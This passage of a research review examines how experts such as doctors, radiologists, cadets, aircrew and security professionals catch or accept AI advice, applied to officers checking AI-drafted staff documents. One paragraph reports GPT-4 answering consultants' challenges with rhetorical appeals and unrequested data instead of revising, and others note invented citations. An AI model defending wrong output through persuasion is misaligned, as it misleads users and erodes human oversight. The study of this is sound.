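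The system raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in 48 decisions the doctor was initially right and the system was wrong, and in 17 of them the doctor gave up the right answer. When the system was right and the doctor was initially wrong, the doctor adopted its answer 64 per cent of the time, so the doctors did not simply defer. Twenty of the 46 doctors had finished their specialist training at least ten years earlier. Accuracy rose by a similar amount at every level of experience, but Chanda and colleagues do not report how often doctors at each level resisted wrong advice, so it is unclear whether experience helped them resist it.

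These doctors gave their own answers first, as the major would by estimating the march time before opening the draft, but they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the system disagreed. Answering first may have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because no group saw the advice straight away.

In the trial reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI system sometimes suggested a wrong diagnosis. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their own first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases, or 57 per cent. When it was hidden from them, their diagnosis still matched it 40 per cent of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. Without this baseline, the 57 per cent figure would have suggested severe automation bias.

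People and models often go wrong on the same cases because the same evidence misleads both. If an intelligence summary wrongly reports that the enemy has left the far bank, the model will probably repeat the claim, and a major might well have believed it without the model. Failing to catch the claim would still be her error, but the model would not have caused it.

### More to check, or more to be persuaded by

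Unlike a mark on a scan, written advice can give reasons, which might help an expert find where the argument fails or might convince them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in the advice were GPT-4's own, and the researchers added none.

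The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first diagnosis on its list when it gave a list. The ranges cover both cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones.

| Form of advice | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

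Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above the control group and 7.2 above those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct. The table only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted far fewer errors than those who saw a list, but there was no visible difference between them and those who saw only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses more often when they saw the reasoning, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often in that format (80 per cent of cases against 75).

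It also isn't clear that the radiologists checked the reasoning. Those in the step-by-step group followed a correct diagnosis 94 per cent of the time when its explanation was faulty, compared with 91 per cent when the explanation was sound. They may have compared the diagnosis with the scan and paid little attention to the argument. That is harmless if only the diagnosis matters, but in a staff estimate the argument matters too, because the commander may use it for the next decision.

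The format that listed five options produced the worst results. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so readers stop considering other options. Layton and colleagues raised the same concern about showing pilots several routes. However, GPT-4 made more mistakes in the list format, and on partly different cases, so the format may not fully explain the worse results. In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the format that showed its reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

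The effects were similar for radiologists with more than twelve years in the field and those with less, and for generalists and specialists. Like the comparison in Yu's study, this one combines right and wrong advice, so it can't show whether the more experienced radiologists rejected more of the wrong advice.

Experts can also check the citations in a system's answer. In Chanda's study, doctors had to say whether each cited passage supported the system's answer. In cases where the doctor was initially right and the system was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 where they thought no passage supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

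Citations that looked supportive seem to have made the doctors less able to tell right advice from wrong, as well as more trusting. Where doctors saw no support, they rejected 92 per cent of the wrong answers and 66 per cent of the right ones that contradicted their own, a d′ of about 1.0. Where they saw support, they rejected 35 and 23 per cent, a d′ of about 0.3. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they already believed the answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question.

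These doctors were given the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and told to judge them. Without that, experts may not check the sources. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that only one of ten researchers evaluating a system that answered questions about scholarly papers checked the citations without prompting. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal tools that cite real cases for principles the cases don't contain. Even a lawyer who knows the law well can discover that only by reading the case.

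In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, business consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem chosen to be beyond its abilities reached the right answer less often than colleagues without it. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a later study of 244 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged GPT-4's analysis, it produced more arguments instead of revising it, with appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 also gave users large amounts of data they hadn't requested.

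This would mainly weaken the last step of the catch rate, because an officer who notices an error and queries it may end up less sure than before. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went further than the study supports in telling MIT Sloan that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer, in which case the model was not obviously wrong to defend its analysis.

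No trial described here isolates the effect of fluency. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this. A direct test would give experts the same wrong advice in polished prose and in clumsy prose. The catch rates don't show that text is generally more dangerous than marks or categories. Chanda's doctors resisted about 65 per cent of the wrong answers that contradicted their right ones, and Biro's caught about 30 per cent of the errors, while catch rates in Dratsch's groups ranged from 20 to 46 per cent. The rates vary as much within each medium as between them, and the tasks differ too much for a closer comparison.

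### Right advice that experts turn down

Experts who resist a model's errors may also resist its correct answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American doctors in late 2023 without planting errors in the model's advice. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 92, using a prompt the researchers had carefully refined. Some of the doctors with GPT-4 probably rejected good advice, and others may never have obtained it because their prompts were less refined.

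Access to GPT-4 raised the scores of fully qualified doctors by 0.5 points and those of residents by 3. Doctors who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points, while the rest gained nothing. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit a wider pattern that Medical Economics described in August 2026, in which algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. The advanced residents in Dusunceli Atman's study are an exception, since they accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than their juniors did.

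### Results from older models

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these trials. This matters less where researchers chose which advice would be wrong, as they did in both trials of AI-trained doctors, in Biro's study and in the residents' study. Those four studies mainly measure how readers respond to well-written false statements, and a better model doesn't make readers more alert. But three of the four put errors in about half the cases. A good current model may be wrong far less often on such tasks, and in ways that are harder to see.

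Spitzer's and Chanda's results depend more on the model, because those trials used the mistakes the model happened to make. The consultants' result depends on it most, because it describes how GPT-4 responded when challenged, which a developer can change. Goh's finding may matter more now than it did in 2023. If models are now further ahead of doctors on written cases, doctors lose more accuracy by refusing their advice.

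*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. An officer who stops opening the references because the software is newer would be relying on an improvement that did not reliably happen.

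## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and security professionals

Researchers have also tested West Point cadets, French military aircrew and American national security professionals, whose work resembles an officer's more than a doctor's does. But the advice in these experiments was a one-word identification, an image or a number, none of it written by a language model, so it was less like a staff estimate than ChatGPT's diagnoses were.

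### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers selected people from a larger survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Everyone learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft.

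In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and chose at random whether it was right. Their main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, because a hidden feature in the harder rounds made the advice impossible to check by eye.

| | Cadets | Public |
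|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets' 3.9 and 8.3 per cent differ mainly because their denominators differ. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such rounds. The base of 516 therefore seems to include nearly all of them, whether the advice was right or wrong. Only about half of those rounds could have led a cadet into an error. Twenty errors in about 258 rounds is 7.8 per cent, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0 per cent. The adjusted figures are the better guide to what happens when the AI is wrong, because they count only rounds with wrong advice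 and allow for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

The figures measure how much accuracy people lost by switching to wrong advice. Everyone who switched gave up a right answer, so wrong advice lowered the cadets' accuracy by about 8 percentage points compared with their own first answers, and the public's by about 18. Subtracting the cadets' 8.3 percent from 100 does not give the rate at which they caught wrong advice. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI then agreed with him, he had no reason to switch, and the round didn't count as an error even though he had caught nothing. The cadets were better protected than the public but not fully protected. The experiment measured this directly as lost accuracy, which most of the medical trials could not do.

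The figures for right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat every failure to switch to right advice as algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But if about half of the 516 rounds had right advice, the 229 failures to switch would be nearly nine-tenths of those rounds. Most of these cadets had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. The researchers do acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

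Overall, the cadets also changed their answers only about half as often as the public, whether the advice came from the AI or the human analyst. They may have been better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may have been less willing to change their answers at all. Calculating d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, requires knowing how often the advice contradicted a participant's first answer, and the published figures don't include that.

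### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training is a likely reason for the cadets' advantage. All cadets, including English majors, study military technology and learn to work with AI, and they expect to depend on such systems in combat. They also knew more about AI than the public. In an AI quiz, 14 per cent of cadets answered both questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of respondents to the larger survey from which the public group came. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's uses and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they rejected the claim that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public accepted it.

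The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they were told it was still being tested, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers see this as well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment a well-tested source was no more likely to be right, so the label couldn't help the cadets detect errors. An officer who knows that the army has approved a language model might likewise check its drafts less, even though she can't tell from the approval which drafts are wrong.

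The researchers say they can't prove that training produced the difference, and they call for similar experiments with sergeants, other services, and mid- and late-career officers.

The two groups differed in many other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, and the cadets took it in May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and because most people's understanding of AI is still at an early stage. Their argument is more convincing for performance on the task than for attitudes to advice, which could easily have changed. The cadets were also mostly men (72 per cent, against 43 per cent of the public), more of them studied science or engineering, and they had volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

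A simpler explanation is that only the cadets could do the task. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, when guessing between the two possible answers would score 50 per cent. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to defend an answer when a machine disagrees. If both groups began the easier rounds about as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up roughly 11 per cent of their right answers and the public 35 per cent.

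Practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice in the regression, which estimates how each factor relates to errors while holding the others constant. This seems to count against this explanation, but the measure of error would tend to hide an effect of skill. Suppose a skilled participant starts with 80 right answers in 100 and gives up 10 per cent of them, while an unskilled one starts with 50 and gives up 16 per cent. Both switch to wrong advice eight times, so they count as equally susceptible in the regression, even though the skilled participant is much less likely to give up a right answer.

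AI background did not predict errors either. This is some evidence against the idea that AI training protected the cadets, since people who knew more about AI would then be expected to make fewer errors. But the index of AI background is crude. It combines two quiz questions with items about programming, apps and where people had heard of AI, and it does not measure practice at finding an AI's mistakes. The difference between cadets and the public is also imprecise, because the cadets made only 20 of these errors. Given the regression's margin of error, being a cadet could have cut the odds of following wrong advice by anything from about a fifth to four-fifths.

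The main limitation in applying this experiment to officers is the cadets' age. They averaged under 23 and had not yet commanded anyone, so the experiment does not measure the effect of years of service. It is better evidence that people who can do a task resist wrong advice about it, or that West Point selects and trains careful people. A colonel who left the academy long before it taught cadets to work with AI would have some of those advantages but not all.

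The task was also much easier to check than a staff estimate. The cadets had a guide to the three features, and the advice was a single word with no supporting argument. The AI was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A good language model might therefore mislead more cadets than this algorithm did.

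### A little knowledge of AI

The public group came from the survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The sample was large enough to test how reliance on AI changes as people learn more about it. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance to peak among people who knew a little about AI.

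The results roughly fit that pattern. People at the bottom of the AI background index had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. The most reliant people scored close to the average on the index, so "a little knowledge" here describes the typical respondent.

These figures combine right and wrong advice, so the decline at the top may only mean that people who know a lot about AI reject more of its advice. The survey also found that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This suggests that AI literacy can help people tell right advice from wrong, at least when they have little skill in the task.

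The evidence is weakest at the top of the index, where it matters most, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study also didn't assign people to learn about AI, and those who know a lot about it may be better educated or more careful with surveys. The Pakistani doctors were still far from safe after 20 hours of AI training, which suggests that knowing about AI may move a person along this curve without making the errors easy to see.

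People who were better at the task also relied less on AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. But both groups changed their answers about 24 per cent of the time when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. If officers behave the same way, a skilled reader may be more likely to miss an error in a model's draft once a trusted colleague has signed it.

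### Aircrew choosing between a soldier and a drone

Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, compared groups with different levels of military experience, which the West Point research can't do. They tested 37 French student military pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46. All the older men had flown close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops.

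In each of 64 trials, participants had five seconds to choose between two satellite images. The images showed different places that both fitted the description of the target. One image came from a soldier on the ground who guides aircraft to targets, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Participants also saw a reliability figure of 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent for each source.

| Stated reliability | Students chose the soldier | Experienced aircrew chose the soldier |
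|---|---|---|
| Soldier higher | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI higher | 37% | 28% |

The researchers had predicted that the older men would favour the AI, partly because in an earlier experiment by Joseph Lyons and Charlene Stokes, 40 people from an air base, averaging 36 years old, relied more on an automated aid as the risk increased. But when the AI and the soldier were equally reliable, the older men, who were experienced French aircrew, clearly preferred the soldier. The students leaned the same way, but their preference could have been due to chance, and so could the gap between the two groups (p = 0.08).

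Marchand and colleagues emphasise the experts' preference for a human source, but the top and bottom rows of the table also show that the experienced men followed the more reliable source more often than the students did, whether that was the soldier or the AI. The difference was statistically clear only when the soldier was more reliable. Experience may therefore make people use reliability information more consistently, and the researchers suggest that squadron training standardises behaviour. The experienced men still chose the soldier 28 per cent of the time when they knew that the AI was more reliable, but chose the AI only 11 per cent of the time when they knew that the soldier was.

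The experiment can't show whether experience helps people catch errors. Neither image was verifiably wrong, and the researchers had built the pairs so that people would find both equally plausible. The older men's knowledge of targets could therefore do little to help them choose. These men differed from the students in age as well as experience, and had spent years working with human controllers, whom they had good reason to trust. The task was also unlike staff work, where an officer reading a model's draft rarely has a colleague's draft to compare it with, let alone an accurate reliability score for each.

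### Professionals who discounted good advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that national security professionals reject too much advice. The study compared 70 of them, mostly US government employees or contractors, with 301 people recruited online. The professionals averaged 46 years old and made forecasts at work more often than the online group did.

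Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the chances of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their estimates. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but both groups saw the same numbers.

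The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 30 per cent, sees advice of 54 and moves to 42 has given the advice a weight of 12 ÷ 24, or 0.5. That is about right for one other person's opinion when neither person is known to be the better judge, because averaging two opinions tends to cancel some of their errors. In most studies people give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The professionals gave it less weight than that, whether it came from an algorithm or people. The online group gave more weight to the algorithm.

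The professionals forecast about as accurately as the online group when the advice came from people, but less accurately when it came from an algorithm, because the online group used the algorithm's advice and the professionals mostly didn't. Logg and colleagues point to a similar result in law, where experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts.

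The result is more about willingness to take advice than ability to judge it. The algorithm gave the cyber sanctions only a 12 per cent chance, and they happened two days before the deadline. The researchers scored accuracy from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). The algorithm's advice scored 1.55, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.5. Ignoring the advice was therefore likely to help. But the published accuracy results combine all three forecasts, so they don't show whether the professionals did better than the online group when the advice was poor. The study also used only three forecasts, including one about car sales.

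Overconfidence could explain why professionals ignore advice, since people who feel sure of their own estimate see little reason to change it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), based on surveys of some 2,000 national security officials, found that statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 58 per cent of the time. The surveys tested intuitive judgments rather than formal analysis, which may be why the result differs so much from Mandel and Barnes's study, in which intelligence analysts' official forecasts were slightly underconfident. The judgments an officer makes while skimming a draft between meetings are probably more like the survey answers than the official forecasts.

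In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, members of the public chose whose estimate would determine their bonus pay. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent of those choosing between an algorithm and their own estimate. Professionals who trust their own judgment more may well be less willing to choose the algorithm, though this experiment didn't include any.

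Discounting all advice probably does not protect senior officers from automation bias. The professionals and the West Point cadets committed themselves to an estimate before they saw any advice, whereas an officer who opens a model's draft usually has no estimate of her own to defend. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who saw the computer's route before working out their own often accepted it without examining the details. A colonel who dismisses a model when it contradicts his forecast might still approve a march table that he never thought about.

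### Players who said they knew the game

*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), a study from the US Army Research Laboratory, recruited 529 people online to play a game about cooperation. People sometimes cite it as evidence that experienced soldiers ignore AI and do worse as a result, but the players were not soldiers, and the study did not show that those who did worse were experienced. In the game, three diners split a restaurant bill equally, and in each round the player orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. Lobster always gives the player a better result in that round, but the other two diners, both computer programs, tend to copy the player's last choice, so ordering it can lead to worse results later.

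An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended a dish whenever the player asked. The researchers gave different players versions with no added errors, some errors or many errors. Players made the best choice 59 per cent of the time. The Guru recommended the best choice 78 per cent of the time in its best version and 60 per cent in its worst, so almost any player would have done at least as well by following it.

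Before playing, people rated how familiar they were with games of this kind. After some training, they took an 11-question test of how well they understood this one. The two measures pointed in opposite directions:

| | Said they were familiar with such games | Scored well on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best choices made | Slightly fewer | Slightly more |
| Followed the Guru's advice | Less | Slightly more |
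| Awareness of what was happening in the game | No clear link once test scores were included | Higher |

People who claimed more familiarity also tended to score lower on the test. Schaffer and colleagues therefore treat the rating as a sign of overconfidence, which is what they had chosen it to measure. The study is better evidence that skill should be separated from a feeling of familiarity than that experience is generally harmful. An officer's years of service could produce either the skill or the feeling. The link between claimed familiarity and poor play was also very weak, explaining only about 1 per cent of the variation in players' choices.

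The Guru's explanations were bar charts of the expected points from each dish. Among players who said they knew almost nothing about such games, the explanations raised the rate at which they followed the advice from about 30 to 40 per cent. They had no clear effect on how often the others followed it. In the quarter of players who claimed the most familiarity, explanations reduced awareness of how the other diners were behaving, which the researchers suspect was due to information overload. Language models nearly always include explanations with their advice, so this result gives some reason to worry that the explanations distract self-assured readers without making them better at judging the advice.

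One version of the Guru required players to estimate how the other diners would respond before it recommended a dish. Players followed this version's advice less when it contained more errors, but errors made no such difference with the automatic version, which needed no estimates from players. The players who made estimates had evidently thought enough about the problem to notice that something was wrong. This is the best support in any of these studies for having officers work out part of the answer before they see the model's, although the game was simple and players could test their estimates by moving a slider.

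The Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) reported that two-thirds of the players' decisions disagreed with the AI, however many errors it made. Players chose between only two dishes, so a player who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time. The two-thirds probably includes many rounds in which players never asked for advice, so it shows that players ignored the AI more than that they considered its advice and rejected it.

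### Stated trust and behaviour

Much of what researchers know about officers and AI comes from surveys. Paul Lushenko has surveyed members of the US military about their trust in AI, and he and Robert Sparrow have surveyed cadets about its role in future wars. Kahn and colleagues summarise the results as showing that these groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how the military should use and oversee it. The results are reassuring about the rules these groups might write, but they don't show how an officer would treat a wrong march time from an AI in the middle of the night.

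The experiments give good reason to distinguish people's attitudes to advice from their behaviour. Players in the Dining Guru experiment who claimed the most familiarity with the game said they trusted the Guru more than other players did, but they followed its advice less. James Schaffer, who led the study, told the Army Research Laboratory that people may not be honest about their trust, or may not know how they behave. The players may also have thought the advice was good but believed they could do better. Gaube's radiologists rated AI advice lower but followed it just as often.

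At West Point, researchers asked participants how much they agreed with seven statements about AI, including that it was dangerous, that it was exciting and that it was more accurate than humans. Participants' scores did not predict which of them followed the AI when it was wrong.

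## How knowing doctrine helps and hinders error spotting

An officer reading a machine-drafted order knows how its paragraphs are normally arranged, what each term commits a unit to, and what a sound plan tends to look like. This knowledge should help the officer notice departures from the usual pattern. But language models are very good at following patterns, and the same knowledge could make a draft that follows them seem sounder than it is.

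The experiments with cadets, aircrew and security professionals can't show which effect is stronger, because none of the advice had a doctrinal form. Any conclusion about officers is therefore inferred from laboratory research on other people who know a subject well, such as graduate students, football fans and chess masters.

### Reading past a wrong word

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They told participants that some questions might be distorted, but the participants still gave the ordinary answer to 52.3 per cent of the distorted ones, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. When the researchers moved the wrong name to the start of a statement and asked whether the statement was true or false, the figure fell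 to 26.5 per cent.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *The Moses illusion*, describe a two-step explanation. The reader first roughly compares the question with what she remembers. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God that involved water, so the match is close enough that nothing seems wrong. She then inspects the word carefully only if the comparison raises a doubt. If the question names Nixon instead, the match is poor and the illusion disappears. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) also attributes the illusion to similarity in meaning between the wrong word and the right one.

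*Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) tested whether people still make this mistake in a subject they know very well. Graduate students in biology and history looked for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were searching for gold. Each group was expert in only one of the two fields, so a general difference in carefulness can't explain the results, as it might when researchers compare cadets with the public.

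Expertise made the students less likely to fall for errors in their own field or to repeat them later. But they still missed some, even when the researchers bolded and underlined the wrong words. An article in The Conversation gives the example of biology graduate students who try to answer a question about how many oxygen atoms water contains besides its two helium atoms, which should be hydrogen.

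The bold print makes it unlikely that the students simply skipped the wrong words. They probably saw the words and knew the facts, but didn't check the words against what they knew. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge truth by shortcuts instead of retrieving what they know. An officer could therefore look straight at a wrong term without noticing the error, particularly if its meaning is close to that of the right term.

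Song and Schwarz found that when print was hard to read, people caught more questions with a false premise but answered fewer questions without one correctly. A staff that printed its drafts in a hard-to-read typeface might likewise catch more errors but make new mistakes about correct passages.

In *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010), participants were more likely to catch an error when errors were common. If a language model rarely misuses terms, a staff may therefore miss a larger share of the model's mistakes than a laboratory study with many planted errors would suggest.

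### Repeating a claim that readers know is false

Staff documents repeat one another. The claim that the enemy won't defend the far bank may appear in the intelligence summary, the estimate, the order and the commander's briefing, especially if a language model drafts each document from the one before. Repetition makes a claim easier to process and therefore more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

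In a typical experiment, participants read statements and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small but robust effect.

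Researchers had long assumed that knowledge protects people, so that hearing "the Atlantic is the largest ocean" several times wouldn't persuade anyone who knew about the Pacific. Fazio and colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) and found that repetition also made statements seem truer when participants had the relevant knowledge. They compared two models of how a reader judges a false statement:

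knowledge first: P(says "true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: P(says "true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

K is the chance that the reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, F is the chance that she relies on how easily the statement reads, and G is the chance that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. Suppose, with invented figures, that K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.3. If knowledge comes first, her chance of accepting a false statement rises from 6 to 6.5 per cent. If fluency comes first, it rises from 24 to 33.5 per cent. Under the fluency-first model, even perfect knowledge wouldn't protect her when she relied on how easily the statement read, because she wouldn't consult that knowledge.

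Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better, which would mean that expertise offers less protection. But when Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, improved both models and applied them to seven existing data sets, neither was clearly better. They also point out that Fazio's team had counted a falsehood as "known" if as few as 60 per cent of people in a preliminary test answered correctly.

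Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments to test the models against each other, and both favoured the knowledge-first model. In one, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the obvious ones. Firm knowledge seems to reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

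In the other experiment, 126 students in Germany saw a hint before each statement. Some hints were irrelevant, while others supplied the fact needed to judge the statement. For the false claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, the useful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Useful hints made students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but didn't change how much repetition swayed them. A staff could similarly require each important claim in a draft to appear beside the figure or report it is based on.

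On this evidence, an officer's firm knowledge of a term's definition should largely protect her from repetition of a wrong one. She doesn't have the same protection against a false claim about what the enemy will do, because she has no stored fact that contradicts it. Under both models, if she can't retrieve any relevant knowledge, she relies on fluency and guesswork.

However, these experiments tested repeated claims, not repeated formats. Ye and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effect depends on the repeated statement keeping its meaning, so a familiar layout probably doesn't make new content seem true in this way. They also found that the effect depends on what people do when they first see a claim, and they recommend judging its truth at that point. By that reasoning, the best time to question the sentence about the far bank is when it first appears in the intelligence summary,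 because the major may have read it four times by the time the order arrives.

### Remembering what an order should contain

Knowledge of a subject also affects what people remember reading. In *The Dark Side of Expertise*, Castel, McCabe and colleagues (2007) had 40 undergraduates study a list of body parts and a list of 11 animals that share their names with American football teams, such as dolphins, broncos and falcons. The animal list omitted eagles, panthers and cardinals, which are also team names. After ten minutes on another task, the students wrote down what they remembered. They then took a 30-question football quiz, which was used to divide them into equal groups with high and low knowledge.

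Students who knew more about football remembered more of the animals on the list, but also falsely remembered more of the three that weren't on it. The groups didn't differ on body parts, so a general difference in memory doesn't explain the result. Castel and colleagues suggest that the names on the list activate the reader's knowledge of the whole category, including its missing members. A missing name then comes to mind easily during recall, and the reader mistakes it for one she read.

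An officer also knows by heart what an order usually contains, so if a draft leaves out the arrangements for evacuating casualties, she may later tell the commander that it covered them. Pilots make a similar error when they remember cues they never saw. *Knowing too much* describes four studies in which experts comparing products filled in missing details from memory to make the options easier to compare. A staff comparing two courses of action could make the same mistake if only one came with a fuel estimate.

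Experts who falsely recognise material from their own field may not have worse memory for it. Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, tested American football and ice hockey fans on team logos. The fans wrongly "recognised" more logos from their own sport, but their memory for which logos they had seen was equally strong in both sports. They were readier to answer "seen before" about their own sport because they couldn't tell whether a logo was familiar from the experiment or from years of watching games. When shown unfamiliar photographs of games instead, the fans remembered those from their own sport better.

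If the same holds for officers, their expertise should help them remember what is unusual about an order, and help least with the standard parts they have seen hundreds of times. An officer can easily fix this by checking the draft again instead of trusting her memory of it. None of these studies tested people with the text still in front of them, so the findings apply more to a briefing given from memory than to the first reading of a draft.

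### A familiar solution that hides a better one

The research on chess players studies the task closest to judging a whole plan. It builds on experiments from the 1940s in which Abraham Luchins taught people a method for measuring water with jugs. Over 80 per cent kept using it on problems that had a much simpler solution. When they reached a problem that only the simpler solution could solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who hadn't practised the longer method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

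Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested strong chess players for the effect. They showed the players a position with two ways to win and asked for the shortest. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was a less familiar three-move win. Players who missed the shorter win then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that only the shorter win still worked. Some weaker players saw only this second version.

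| Players (number) | Found the shorter win, familiar win available | Found the shorter win, familiar win removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters (6) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A, two standard deviations above average (8) | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B, one standard deviation above average (8) | Not tested | 13% |
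| Class C, average (8) | Not tested | 0% |

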